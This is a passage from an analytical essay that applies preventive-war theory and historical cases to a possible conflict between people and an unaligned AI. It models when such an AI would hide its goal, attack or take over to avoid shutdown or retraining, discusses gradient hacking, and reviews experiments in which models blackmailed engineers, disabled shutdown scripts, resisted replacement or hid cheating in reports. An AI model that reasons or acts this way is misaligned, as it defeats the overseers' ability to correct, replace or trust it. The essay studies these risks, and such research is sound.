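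A preventive attack also requires the declining side to see the shift coming. Steady growth gives it years of evidence and many chances to act. After an unexpected breakthrough, the declining side may have no good reason to fight by the time it understands what has happened.

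## Does the declining side or the rising side start the war?

In Fearon's and Powell's models, the declining side attacks because waiting makes it weaker. Power-transition theory, the best-known theory of war between rising and ruling states, instead predicts that the rising state will attack when the two rivals are close to equal. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski introduced the theory in *World Politics* (1958).

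If Organski was right that the rising side starts these wars, the danger is greatest when that side has nearly caught up. If the declining side starts them, the danger may peak much earlier, while the rising side still looks weak.

### The rising challenger

Organski saw world politics as a hierarchy. The dominant state sets rules that benefit itself and its friends, and they are satisfied with the result. Some growing states had no part in writing the rules and think they get too little from them. Once such a state has a fair chance of winning, it fights to change the rules, while a rising state that likes the existing order does not. Later researchers defined parity as starting once the challenger has 80% of the dominant state's power. The rising side in the running example reaches that point around month 10, when it holds 44% of all resources.

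Supporters of the theory have disagreed about whether war comes before or after the challenger overtakes the dominant state. The political scientist Jack Levy describes how their views changed in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of a book on the subject. Organski first argued, based on a few cases from the 1930s, that the challenger attacks before overtaking, to speed up the transition. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler looked at more cases and concluded that the challenger attacks afterward. By 2000, other researchers in the same tradition were reporting that war is more likely before the challenger overtakes. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts* (1999), DiCicco and Levy judged that the research programme was generally making progress, but counted its treatment of timing and of who starts the war among its weak points.

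An early attack by the challenger is hard to explain, because the challenger would probably lose. If its chances improve every month, it should avoid conflict and wait. Organski himself called it foolish for a rising state to attack while it was still weaker. Levy accepts that anger or wounded pride might make leaders act too soon, and that loyalty to allies can make a rising state uncompromising, as it may have done with Russia before 1914. But these reasons have little to do with the balance of power, which is supposed to be the theory's explanation for war.

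### The declining power

Levy's work attributes the motive for war to the declining side. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (Levy, 1987) proposed that this motive depends on how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a later war is, and its chance of winning now. In *Preventive War* (2011), Levy added that a permanent shift in power is more dangerous than a temporary one, and that a fast shift leaves less time to find allies or reach an understanding.

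Dale Copeland developed a more complete theory in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He argued that major wars usually begin with a dominant military power that sees itself declining. Such a state has more reason to launch a preventive attack when there are only two great powers, because it has less hope of finding allies later and less reason to fear that a damaging war would leave it exposed to a third power. A contest between one unaligned AI and a united human side would be of this more dangerous, two-power kind.

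| | Power-transition theory | Levy and Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | A dissatisfied rising side | The declining side |
| When | Near parity, either before or after overtaking | Before overtaking, while the declining side still expects to win |
| Whether satisfaction matters | War requires a dissatisfied rising side | The declining side may attack even a satisfied rival if it doubts that the satisfaction will last |

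The timing of attacks could help distinguish these theories. In the running example, a moderately patient declining side would attack when its rival held only 6% of resources, a year before month 0 and 22 months before the rival reaches parity in Organski's sense. The identity of the attacker can be misleading, because a state that wants a preventive war may provoke its rival into moving first. Historians therefore need to know what each government expected, as well as who fired the first shot.

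Peaceful transitions are also hard to interpret. The United States overtook Britain in economic output between 1875 and 1880 without a war between them. Power-transition theorists say that the United States was satisfied with the order Britain had built. Preventive-war theorists can reply that by the 1890s Britain had a more threatening rival in Germany and less reason to fear what the Americans would do with their strength.

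Some power-transition theorists argue that the dominant state would not attack first because a preventive war would break the state's own rules and frighten its allies. In his review, Levy finds this unpersuasive, since allies who like the existing order should worry more about a new power replacing it. He treats an attack by the rising side and an attack by the declining side as two separate ways a power shift can lead to war, which seems sensible because evidence for one does not rule out the other.

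The theories differ most when the human side is rising and the unaligned AI is declining. If the humans are content with the existing order, power-transition theory predicts peace, but Levy and Copeland would expect the AI to consider attacking while it still could.

### What the statistics show

Organski and Kugler's own test compared the strongest states, using national output to measure power. They found war in five of the ten cases in which one contender was overtaking another, and in none of the ten cases without overtaking. But those five cases come from only four wars: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. Levy agrees with the political scientist Steve Chan, whose book the roundtable reviews, that the first two do not belong in the test because none of the states involved was challenging Britain's global position. Chan also lists great-power wars that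 happened without any transition, so overtaking is not necessary for war.

The test also left out satisfaction, which Organski considered essential. Researchers have tried to measure it by comparing states' alliances or borrowing costs, but according to Levy's review, every attempt has met serious objections. J. Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory in the same roundtable, says that studies consistently find war more likely near parity, and that challengers attack after a transition more often than dominant states attack to prevent one. Levy thinks researchers have paid far too little attention to who starts these wars.

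Lemke's *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003) was the first general statistical study of the preventive motive. Lemke defined the motive in measurable terms, counted how often it was present when states fought, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was common but had no consistent effect. This is a problem for Levy and Copeland, because it suggests that most states with a preventive motive do not act on it.

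The study may not have captured what leaders expected. Levy notes that standard measures of national strength miss sudden changes, such as a railway that lets Russia move troops to East Asia, a large arms sale or a nuclear programme. These are also the changes most likely to alarm a rival. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to solve part of this problem with a statistical model that forecasts each state's future power. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, other states become more likely to start a war against it. This supports the preventive theory fairly directly, because the test uses forecasts of power and takes into account which state attacked.

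In *Unfair Fights*, Schub asked which declining states are most likely to attack, and argued that a strong state needs a smaller shift in power to make war worthwhile when its rival is weak than if its rival were stronger. He tested this on the power shifts that states expected from their rivals' nuclear programmes. The risk of conflict was highest when a dominant state faced a rising rival with weak conventional forces. Rivals approaching parity were not especially likely to fight, which contradicts power-transition theory. However, a nuclear programme is an unusual kind of growth because it can suddenly transform a weak state's position.

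*Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* extended Lemke's study of pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992 by adding the cost of borrowing. A rising side that can borrow against its future wealth can offer its rival more than its current wealth allows, so cheap loans should make peace easier. Consistent with this prediction, higher interest rates made war more likely in the data. The paper's model also implies that an unlikely but extreme power shift is more dangerous than a likely but moderate one.

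The newer tests suggest that the declining side is more likely to start the war, but they do not show that preventive war is common. War between any two states is rare in a given year, so even if a factor substantially raises its probability, peace can remain much more likely.

### Allison's sixteen cases

The most widely quoted figure on rising powers comes from Graham Allison's project at Harvard's Belfer Center. The project's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve ended in war. The name refers to the ancient historian Thucydides, who thought Sparta's fear of a rising Athens had made war inevitable.

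The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* says that the project aimed to include every case since 1500, relying on leading historians' judgement, and that the usual worries about biased selection therefore do not arise. This holds only if it is clear what counts as a case. A replication study at New York University notes that the project never formally defined "rising" and "ruling" powers. A 2019 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the list includes Sweden's challenge to the Habsburgs but not Prussia's to Austria.

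Allison's list of cases has also changed. In a review of Allison's *Destined for War*, MacDougall (2017) found that Allison had earlier cited eleven wars in fifteen cases, and that one peaceful case had since replaced another. The project's website listed fourteen more candidates, half of which had ended in war. Adding all of them would lower the proportion of wars from 75% to 63%. Hanania writes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that Allison acknowledges the work might not survive statistical scrutiny.

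Alliances, rather than the power shift, might explain the wars. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* sorted the same sixteen cases by whether alliances were involved. Nine of the ten cases with alliances ended in war, compared with three of the six without. With so few cases, a difference at least this large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in eight, so alliances are not a well-supported explanation either.

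The figure of twelve in sixteen does not separate wars that rising powers started from wars that declining powers started. The Belfer Center's summaries describe both. In the 1520s France, the ruling power, feared encirclement by the Habsburgs and urged its allies to invade Habsburg lands. A few years later the Ottomans, a rising power, invaded Hungary and besieged Vienna. Rising powers can evidently fear the future too. Sweden was rising when it attacked the Habsburgs in 1630, but its king argued that the enemy was moving closer and that Sweden should strike before the war reached its own territory.

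The First World War fits either theory, depending on which of Germany's rivals one considers. Allison describes the war mainly as a struggle between a rising Germany and a ruling Britain, so Germany's attack looks like one by a rising challenger. Levy objects in a review that the naval race with Britain was essentially over by 1912 and that German leaders worried mainly about Russia. Germany was declining relative to Russia, so in that rivalry the declining side attacked.

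### Germany in 1914

German generals expected that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together, because Russia was reforming its army and modernising its railways. They thought they could still beat Russia alone for years to come. But Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could fight at full strength, and faster Russian mobilisation would ruin that plan. German leaders chose to risk war in 1914, but wanted Russia to mobilise first so that Russia would get the blame.

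The plan to defeat France quickly failed, and Germany lost the war in 1918. The Russian empire had collapsed by then, but the war did much to destroy it, so its collapse does not prove that the generals had misjudged its growth. They had, however, badly misjudged the losses a war in 1914 would bring. Lee argues that the declining state's military strategy decides whether a power shift leads to war, and that a plan for rapid manoeuvre makes war more likely than a plan for wearing the enemy down. Germany fits this argument well, since its leaders might have been more cautious if they had expected four years of trench warfare.

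### Britain and France in the 1930s

In March 1936 Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, which it had agreed to keep demilitarised. Britain and France did not fight. Germany was rearming fast, and many people have since argued that the two countries should have fought then rather than in 1939.

Levy gives two explanations. In earlier research with Norrin Ripsman, he found that British leaders thought Germany's advantage would be temporary. On that view, appeasement gave Britain time to rearm, and fighting early would have meant fighting at the worst moment. Scott Silverstone emphasises a different fear, that even a successful attack would not solve Britain's security problem and would leave an unstable peace that few people accepted as legitimate.

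Britain's restraint ended in 1939. Slantchev (2005), in *Lecture 7*, argues that Britain had been willing to satisfy German aims that it believed were limited, and decided to resist over Poland once it concluded that Hitler's aims were too large to accommodate. Germany conquered France in 1940. This episode is the strongest case against waiting, but the argument relies on knowledge of Hitler's intentions that the British government did not have in 1936.

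### The United States and the Soviet bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and the United States kept a large lead for several more years. American officials expected a Soviet arsenal to make the United States much less safe, and some military officers and politicians openly favoured attacking first.

Both Truman's and Eisenhower's governments rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union. The early American arsenal was small, and in 1950 the strategy paper NSC-68 concluded that bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet nuclear test, so the nuclear monopoly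 ended before officials expected to have to decide.

Levy quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie's view that the American public would support drastic action only out of great anger or fright, and that a sudden increase in an enemy's capability would not be frightening enough. The Soviet Union eventually caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons, and the two never fought each other directly. The United States later held back from attacking China's nuclear programme. These cases show that a declining power can survive the loss of an enormous advantage, but the risk may not have been small, since the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

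### Iraq's reactor in 1981

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor near Baghdad because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate with a major attack. In the short term, the strike did what Israel wanted with little military loss.

The strike's long-term effect is less clear. Iraq went on to build a larger secret programme for enriching uranium, which the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended. Some historians think the strike turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Levy argues that a strike may gain too little to be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. He also notes that nobody has properly studied when such strikes deter other states from arming and when they encourage them to arm.

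### Iran's nuclear sites in 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025. Nine days later, the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Israel called its attack preemptive, but the aim of stopping Iran from becoming a nuclear power was preventive. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire took effect on 24 June.

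The bombing badly damaged the sites. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that it delayed the program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. International inspectors lost access to this material and still could not verify it in late 2025. A strike can therefore set back a rival's capability while making what remains harder to see, so the attacker is less able to judge whether it needs to strike again.

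### Why declining powers hold back

The declining side attacked in three of these five cases and held back in two. Only Germany deliberately risked a war between great powers. As Schub would predict, Israel and the United States attacked weaker states whose retaliation they thought they could bear. Britain, France and the United States all chose to wait when they faced a rival that could do comparable damage.

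Five famous cases can't show how often declining powers refrain from attacking. Historians look for preventive motives mainly where there was a war or a crisis, and a government that never seriously considered attacking leaves little evidence. Lemke's result is better evidence, and it suggests that restraint is common. Levy says he knows of no war for which the preventive motive alone was sufficient.

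Declining states can often protect themselves without starting a war, by building up their own forces or finding allies, as Britain hoped to do in the 1930s. Israel seemed to lack these options when it attacked Egypt in 1956. Egypt had bought a large quantity of Czech arms the year before, and Levy writes that Israel's leaders had more reason to attack because they had failed to obtain arms from France or the United States and thought another war was inevitable.

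A preventive war also replaces an uncertain future danger with a certain present one. Bismarck compared it to "suicide for fear of death". Elected leaders have a further reason to wait, because they would have to answer for a war now, while their successors would face most of the harm from delay. Levy thinks it plausible that democracies are more reluctant to fight preventive wars, but rejects the claim that they never do.

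These restraints can fail when leaders think all their options are bad. Psychological research suggests that people take larger risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, although it was already weaker, because its leaders expected trade restrictions to cut off essential resources and weaken it further. Levy describes this as an important exception to the rule that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones.

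## Which side would expect to decline, the aligned AI or the unaligned one?

An unaligned AI could have more to fear from delay than the human side, because the people around it might discover its goals, retrain it or replace it with a better model. This could be true even though the human side seems more likely to decline, since AI keeps improving and people do not.

### The case that humans decline

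Goldstein expects humanity to decline, because an AI's chance of winning a war depends on its capabilities, which keep growing. People would therefore face Fearon's commitment problem in any deal with an AI.

Part of the growth comes from scale. When developers train a language model with more data and computing power, its errors in predicting text fall by a predictable amount. This pattern, called a scaling law, has held over many orders of magnitude. Companies can make money from better models, so Goldstein expects them to keep paying for larger ones.

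AI capabilities can also jump. Goldstein cites a 2022 study by Wei and colleagues, who found that models above a certain size could suddenly do tasks that smaller ones failed completely. He considers such jumps especially dangerous because Fearon's reassuring result about territory applies only to smooth shifts in power. AI may also speed up its own development, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner. Jumps and self-improvement would make the shift in power fast as well as large.

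Goldstein adds that the dispute could be about growth itself. An unaligned AI would want to improve itself, and people would want to stop it. A compromise that allows a little self-improvement does not settle the dispute, because it also allows a small shift in power.

The argument from scale is the weakest of these. A scaling law describes errors in predicting text, and nobody knows how a given drop in those errors changes the odds of winning a war. The argument from self-improvement is stronger now than when Goldstein wrote. He had only early examples of AI improving AI, but METR now attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to such self-improvement.

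### Aligned AI improves too

Goldstein uses "AIs" to mean systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. An AI that serves people doesn't meet the first condition, so his analysis leaves it out. He considers a conflict between AI that improves and people who have no improving AI of their own.

This omission reflects a broader doubt about alignment. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne object to the hope that humanity will survive very powerful AI by giving it human values, partly on the grounds that AIs will form goals that conflict with ours. If they are right, there may be no aligned AI. But if some AI is aligned, Goldstein's reasons for expecting AI to grow apply to both sides, since more computing power improves an aligned model too, and an aligned model can also help design its successor. His reasons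 show that AI will gain on people, not that unaligned AI will gain on aligned AI.

In the running example, the unaligned AI starts with 20 units of strength and doubles every six months. The human side has 80 units, all from people and conventional weapons, which do not grow. Now suppose that 20 of those 80 units come instead from aligned AI, which also doubles every six months.

| Month | Unaligned AI's share if the human side has no AI | Unaligned AI's share if the human side has equal AI |
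|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 33% | 29% |
| 12 | 50% | 36% |
| 24 | 80% | 46% |

The human side declines in both cases, so Goldstein is partly right even when aligned AI keeps pace. People's own strength matters less as both AIs grow. But in the second case the human side's share stops falling at 50%, because by then only the two AIs matter and they are equally strong. That total drop of 30 points is barely enough to make a very patient side fight if war would destroy 20% of everything. If the unaligned AI had only a twentieth of all AI strength, its share would never exceed 5%.

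Goldstein's conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that aligned AI does not exist, is scarce or grows more slowly. This could well be true. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that often cheat on very difficult tasks during long runs and do not make this clear in their reports. Other AIs that continue the same project often fail to mention the cheating too. People who rely on such systems may have less aligned AI than they think. They may also be unable to tell which systems are on their side, and so could expect to decline only because they count every AI as a rival.

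### What an unaligned AI has to fear

The forum post *Can the AI afford to wait?* takes the perspective of a hypothetical AI that has acquired a goal its developers did not intend and knows it is still in training. In the usual story, such an AI hides its goal until it is strong enough to be sure of winning.

Waiting is also dangerous for the unaligned AI. Further training might change its goal by accident. The developers might apply a new alignment technique, or abandon the model because a better one appears or because the board fires the chief executive. People would hardly care if training replaced one unintelligible goal with another, but the AI would lose everything it was working for. It might therefore attack before it is ready, so the first takeover attempt might come from a weaker AI than people expect and be easier to defeat.

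An AI might have ways to protect its goal. If it performs well in training only to avoid suspicion, its real goal doesn't affect its performance, so training may put no pressure on that goal to change. The post presents this as doubtful, because training would also do nothing to preserve a goal that makes no difference to performance. An AI might instead steer its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking. This seems very hard, and it would remove the urgency only if the AI learned to do it before it was capable of attempting a takeover. The AI might also accept small changes to its goal, but these can add up to a large one.

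Some commenters on the post questioned whether the AI would consider a takeover at all. They argued that an AI weaker than the rest of the world could trade, seek legal rights or argue openly for its goals, and that its writings might still have influence after its developers deleted it. This is a good objection when the AI's chance of winning is small. Another commenter doubted that AIs will have fixed goals they want to protect. Commenters also disagreed about how rational such an AI would be. One expected some AIs to break out early and others to wait too long, whatever the best strategy was. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of success would behave fairly rationally.

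Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* also suggests that an early unaligned AI should expect more capable models to make it obsolete, even if no one discovers its goal. The essay concerns AIs that have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. To keep any influence, such an AI needs a successor that gains power and is willing to serve the earlier AI's goals.

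Redwood Research thinks an early unaligned AI has poor prospects of getting what it wants through an unaligned successor. The two are unlikely to share a goal if training produces goals more or less at random, and if each cares only about its own experiences, satisfying one would not satisfy the other. A successor might reward its predecessor for helping it, but the two cannot agree on terms in advance. The early AI could also try to shape its successor's training, but it would have to do so in secret, and its own developers had failed at the same task while working openly.

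Readers who commented on *Making deals with early schemers* were less sure that successors would differ so much. One pointed out that an unaligned AI is itself evidence that current training methods produce its goal, so the next model is more likely to share it. Others suggested that developers could make this less likely by varying the training data or the order of the training. That would make it harder for one generation of unaligned AI to help the next. It would also give each generation less reason to wait, so more of them might try to escape or attack early. This may be a good trade for people if the early attempts fail and serve as a warning.

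An individual unaligned model can therefore decline while unaligned AI as a whole rises. Its successors are a threat to it, and people may see them as a threat too. Germany was in a similar position before 1914, rising relative to Britain but declining relative to Russia.

### How a risk of shutdown changes the decision

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculated when an unaligned AI would rather take over than risk being shut down. The AI receives one unit of reward for each step it operates. If it cooperates, people shut it down with a fixed probability in each step, after which it receives nothing. If it takes over, it forgoes the current step's reward and incurs a one-time penalty *C*, but nobody can ever shut it down.

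Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1% per step and the AI's discount factor is 0.99. The AI receives the next step's reward only if it survives, so it values that reward 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 times as much as the same reward now.

- Cooperation is worth 1/(1 − 0.9801) = 50.25.
- Takeover is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) − *C* = 99 − *C*.
- The AI takes over if *C* is below **48.75**.

Without the risk of shutdown, cooperation would be worth 100 to the AI. A 1% risk halves that, and the AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove it. Less patient AIs care much less about the risk. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk, the AI takes over only if it would give up less than about 3.7 steps' worth of reward by doing so. With a discount factor of 0.5, it never takes over, even if the risk is 50% and it would give up no reward to do so.

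Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which removes the main reason for a weak AI to hold back. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, and that trying has no other downside. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its probability of success is at least 50.25/99, or about 51%. The required probability falls quickly as shutdown becomes more likely.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperation | Chance of success the AI needs |
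|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 51% |
| 5% | 16.8 | 17% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9% |

People who become suspicious of an AI and prepare to switch it off may provoke an attack the AI would otherwise have considered hopeless. The risk is greatest if the preparations are visible and slow.

Saklakov also argues that if people understand the AI's calculation and see that it would lose nothing by taking over, they have reason to shut it down first, and the AI has reason to act before they do. He concludes that peace can be stable only if the AI would lose by attacking. An aligned AI meets this condition because it counts harming people or seizing power from them as an enormous loss.

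The conclusion is too strong, because the people in the model can only trust the AI or strike it. They might also make cooperation more attractive. If a takeover would reduce the AI's payoff by 20, it would be worth 79 to the AI. If people cut the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.25% per step, cooperation would be worth about 80, and the AI would have no reason to attack. But people would have to convince the AI that the risk would stay low, which is again a commitment problem.

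### When a growing AI would attack

The AI in this model attacks immediately or never, because waiting does not improve its chances. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if the AI became more capable over time. *Can the AI afford to wait?* says that the AI should then compare how fast its goal decays with how fast its chance of success improves. The running example can supply numbers for this comparison, but the calculation is only an illustration and is not Saklakov's.

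Let the ratio of the AI's resources to its rival's grow at a continuous rate *g*. Let *h* be the rate at which the AI risks losing its opportunity, through shutdown or retraining, and let ρ be its discount rate. Assume that a failed attack is worth nothing and that the AI gains nothing it values while waiting.

- The value of a plan to attack at time *t* is proportional to *p*(*t*) × e^(−(*h* + ρ)*t*).
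- Because *p* equals the AI's share of resources, it grows in proportion to its own size at the rate *g*(1 − *p*).
- Waiting pays while this growth is faster than *h* + ρ, so the AI attacks when **p = 1 − (h + ρ)/g**.

In the running example the ratio doubles every six months, so *g* is about 1.39 per year. A 50% yearly chance of shutdown corresponds to an *h* of about 0.69. If the AI does not discount the future, it attacks when *p* = 1 − 0.69/1.39 = 50%. It waits a year, until the two sides are equal.

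| Yearly chance of shutdown | AI attacks when its chance of winning reaches | Month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 34 |
| 25% | 79% | 24 |
| 50% | 50% | 12 |
| 67% | 20% | 0 |

A slowly growing AI is the most likely to attack early. If the ratio doubled only once a year and the risk of shutdown were still 50%, the AI would attack at once, with a 20% chance of winning. Its strength would be increasing, but too slowly to make up for the danger of waiting, so it would decide whether to attack as a declining side would.

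A rising AI that people may switch off at any time also has a reason to attack near parity, because it can't count on surviving long enough to grow stronger. Power-transition theory predicts that rising sides attack near parity but has trouble explaining why, since a rising state can usually count on still existing next year and so can wait.

However, with a 50% yearly risk, missing the best moment to attack by a year lowers an AI's overall chance of winning by only five percentage points. If it plans to attack at month 12, it has a 50% chance of surviving until then and a 50% chance of winning if it does, or 25% overall. If it attacks at month 0 or plans to attack at month 24, its overall chance is 20%. A forecast of when such an AI would attack could therefore easily be wrong by a year.

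The risk of shutdown would probably change over time too. It might rise as the AI's growth alarmed people, which would lead the AI to attack sooner. It might also fall as people came to depend on the AI, and a reasonably comfortable AI might then keep putting off an attack.

If both sides have the same information, they cannot both expect to decline, because one side's chance of winning is 100% minus the other's. In the example with a 50% yearly risk, the human side has an 80% chance of winning if the attack comes at month 0, 75% if it is due at month 12, and 80% if it is due at month 24, counting a shutdown before the attack as a win for people. But the two sides are unlikely to have the same information. People may not know that an unaligned AI exists, let alone how likely they are to catch it, and the AI may overestimate how much they suspect. Both sides could then expect to decline.

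### How models react to the prospect of replacement

Several experiments have tested whether actual AI models reason this way when they face shutdown or replacement. In the best known, Anthropic's 2025 case study on agentic misalignment, researchers placed models from many developers in fictional situations, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options and had not seen such behaviour in real use. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information made the behaviour less common but did not eliminate it.

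Anthropic's follow-up, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials in this test, but that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. The improvement could be specific to the test, since Anthropic found that training on very similar prompts reduced blackmail without improving behaviour on a separate assessment. But it also found that a small set of quite different examples, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well as a much larger set that resembled the test. This suggests that at least some of the improvement is general. Anthropic still does not think its methods can rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own.

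The research group Palisade tested resistance to shutdown more directly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a test in which a model worked through a series of questions and learned partway through that requesting another would trigger a shutdown script. The model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to comply, and in 7 of 100 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied under the same conditions.

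The large effect of one instruction suggests that o3 was often trying to finish its task and had not understood that shutdown took priority. This explanation fits the remaining 7% less well. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could be evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates the claim that some models resist in some situations, which the experiments support, from the claim that future models will resist when the result would be a catastrophe.

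One Palisade finding especially relevant to preventive war is that models resisted shutdown more when they were told they would never run again. We would expect this if they cared about their future, but they might also be imitating the many stories in which a machine fights for its life.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested models without relying on conflicting instructions. Each model considered the same software upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. It saw the same benchmark scores both times, and the replacement's were on average slightly better. A model showed bias if it advised against the upgrade as the current system but recommended it as the replacement.

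Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 78% for a version of Grok 4. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, because the models could cite the risk or expense of switching. It persisted in a variant where the old system was a known security risk.

A model assigned a role in this test may argue for whichever system it has been told it is. A control partly addresses this problem by having the models judge the same upgrades as outsiders. Those verdicts matched the ones they gave as the replacement, but the most biased models judged differently as the system in use, so the distortion came mainly from resistance to replacement. A low bias score is not necessarily reassuring, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also agreed to be replaced by some models with worse benchmark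 results.

Migliarini and colleagues also varied how they described the successor. When they told one version of Qwen3-30B that the new model was a fine-tuned version of the old one, its bias fell from 77% to 68%. When they mentioned a competitor, it rose to 81%. A version that reasons at length shifted in the same directions, but its results varied so much between runs that they add little. In a separate test with real models, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time and by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. If unaligned AIs similarly preferred successors from their own model family, an early one might not see itself as declining when its developer trained a stronger successor.

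None of this evidence is strong. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning the evidence points towards it but has serious flaws. No study gave good grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

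The experiments on blackmail, shutdown and upgrades also all give the model an existing threat. A model that turns to blackmail when it learns it will soon be shut down is closer to a preemptive attacker than a preventive one. None of these tests shows whether a model would predict months ahead that its position will get worse, and act against people who are not yet planning to replace it.

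## Do theories built for states hold for AI systems?

Fearon and Powell wrote about governments, which have armies, borders and populations. An unaligned AI might have none of these. Goldstein argues that the structure of the two sides matters less than the structure of the game, and Powell's results support him, because the condition that explains preventive war also explains coups and civil wars. It requires only that two sides divide something over time, cannot commit to future divisions, can each secure a share by force at some loss, and face a shifting balance of power. An AI running on rented servers could meet all of these requirements.

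The calculations in earlier sections also assumed that each side acted as a single agent, would lose a lot from war, was patient and risk-neutral, and had some chance of winning. Any of these assumptions could fail for AI, and some of the failures would make war less likely.

### Divided sides

A government may fight to stay in power even if its country would be better off at peace. Powell models this with two states, one of which has two factions. The ruling faction decides whether to fight and divides the state's resources, but it must give the other faction a share λ, less than half, to prevent a coup. It keeps power with probability *r* under peace, and with a higher probability *r*′ if the state fights and wins. If the state loses, both factions get nothing.

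- In peace, the ruling faction expects a fraction *F* = *r*(1 − λ) + (1 − *r*)λ of the state's resources.
- After a victory it expects *F*′, which is the same expression with *r*′ in place of *r*.
- No peaceful division satisfies both the faction and the rival state if ***p*(1 − *d*)(*F*′ − *F*) > *dF***.

Suppose the two states are equally strong and war destroys 20% of the stakes, as at month 12 of the running example. Let λ be 20%, *r* 40% and *r*′ 90%, so that *F* is 44% and *F*′ is 74%. The state as a whole would accept as little as 40% of the stakes, and its rival would concede up to 60%. But the ruling faction wants at least 67%, so the states go to war.

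The ruling faction could be a human government that expects to lose an election, or one generation of an unaligned AI that expects people to replace it. Suppose this AI gets nothing once a successor takes over, has a 25% chance of surviving in peace, and would be secure after a victory. Under Powell's condition, it would choose war if its chance of winning were above about 8%.

Unaligned AIs may also have different goals from one another. Goldstein argues that they could still fight without a common government, because poorly coordinated groups can wage guerrilla or civil wars, and most wars today are civil wars. But poor coordination would weaken them, as in an example he borrows from the strategist Thomas Schelling, where a mob of twenty fails to overpower a man with six bullets because nobody can organise the attack.

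However, a divided side has nobody who can agree to peace for all its members. If each of ten AIs independently had a 5% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 40%. Even copies of one model might not act as one. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes paying AIs not to rebel, notes that paying one copy is enough only if the others care about its payment as much as their own. People are divided too, and an agreement with one government would not stop another from attacking. Divisions therefore probably make at least one war more likely, although a war against one AI should be smaller than a war against all ten.

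### What an AI would lose

In the running example, war destroys 20% of what each side values. An AI that does not care about cities or human lives might lose much less. Goldstein suggests that AIs may attach little value to territory, and germs and poison gas would not harm them directly.

A bargaining range still exists when losses are unequal, because the side that would lose more from war would concede more to avoid it. If a war at month 12 would destroy 40% of what people value and 5% of what the AI values, the AI would accept no less than a 48% share, and people would concede up to 70%. The range is slightly wider than before, but the AI's share at its midpoint rises from 50% to 59%, so people would probably get a worse deal.

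Low losses make preventive war more likely. With equal losses of 20%, very patient sides fight if the balance shifts by more than 25 points. If the AI would lose only 5%, the threshold falls to 18 points when the AI is rising and to 10 points when it is declining. An AI that could rebuild everything within a few years might be even more dangerous, since a patient side cares little about a temporary loss.

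An AI's losses might not be low, though. It needs chips, electricity and factories, which would be among the first targets. An AI that could not yet maintain them without people would also lose a lot by killing those people.

### Risk

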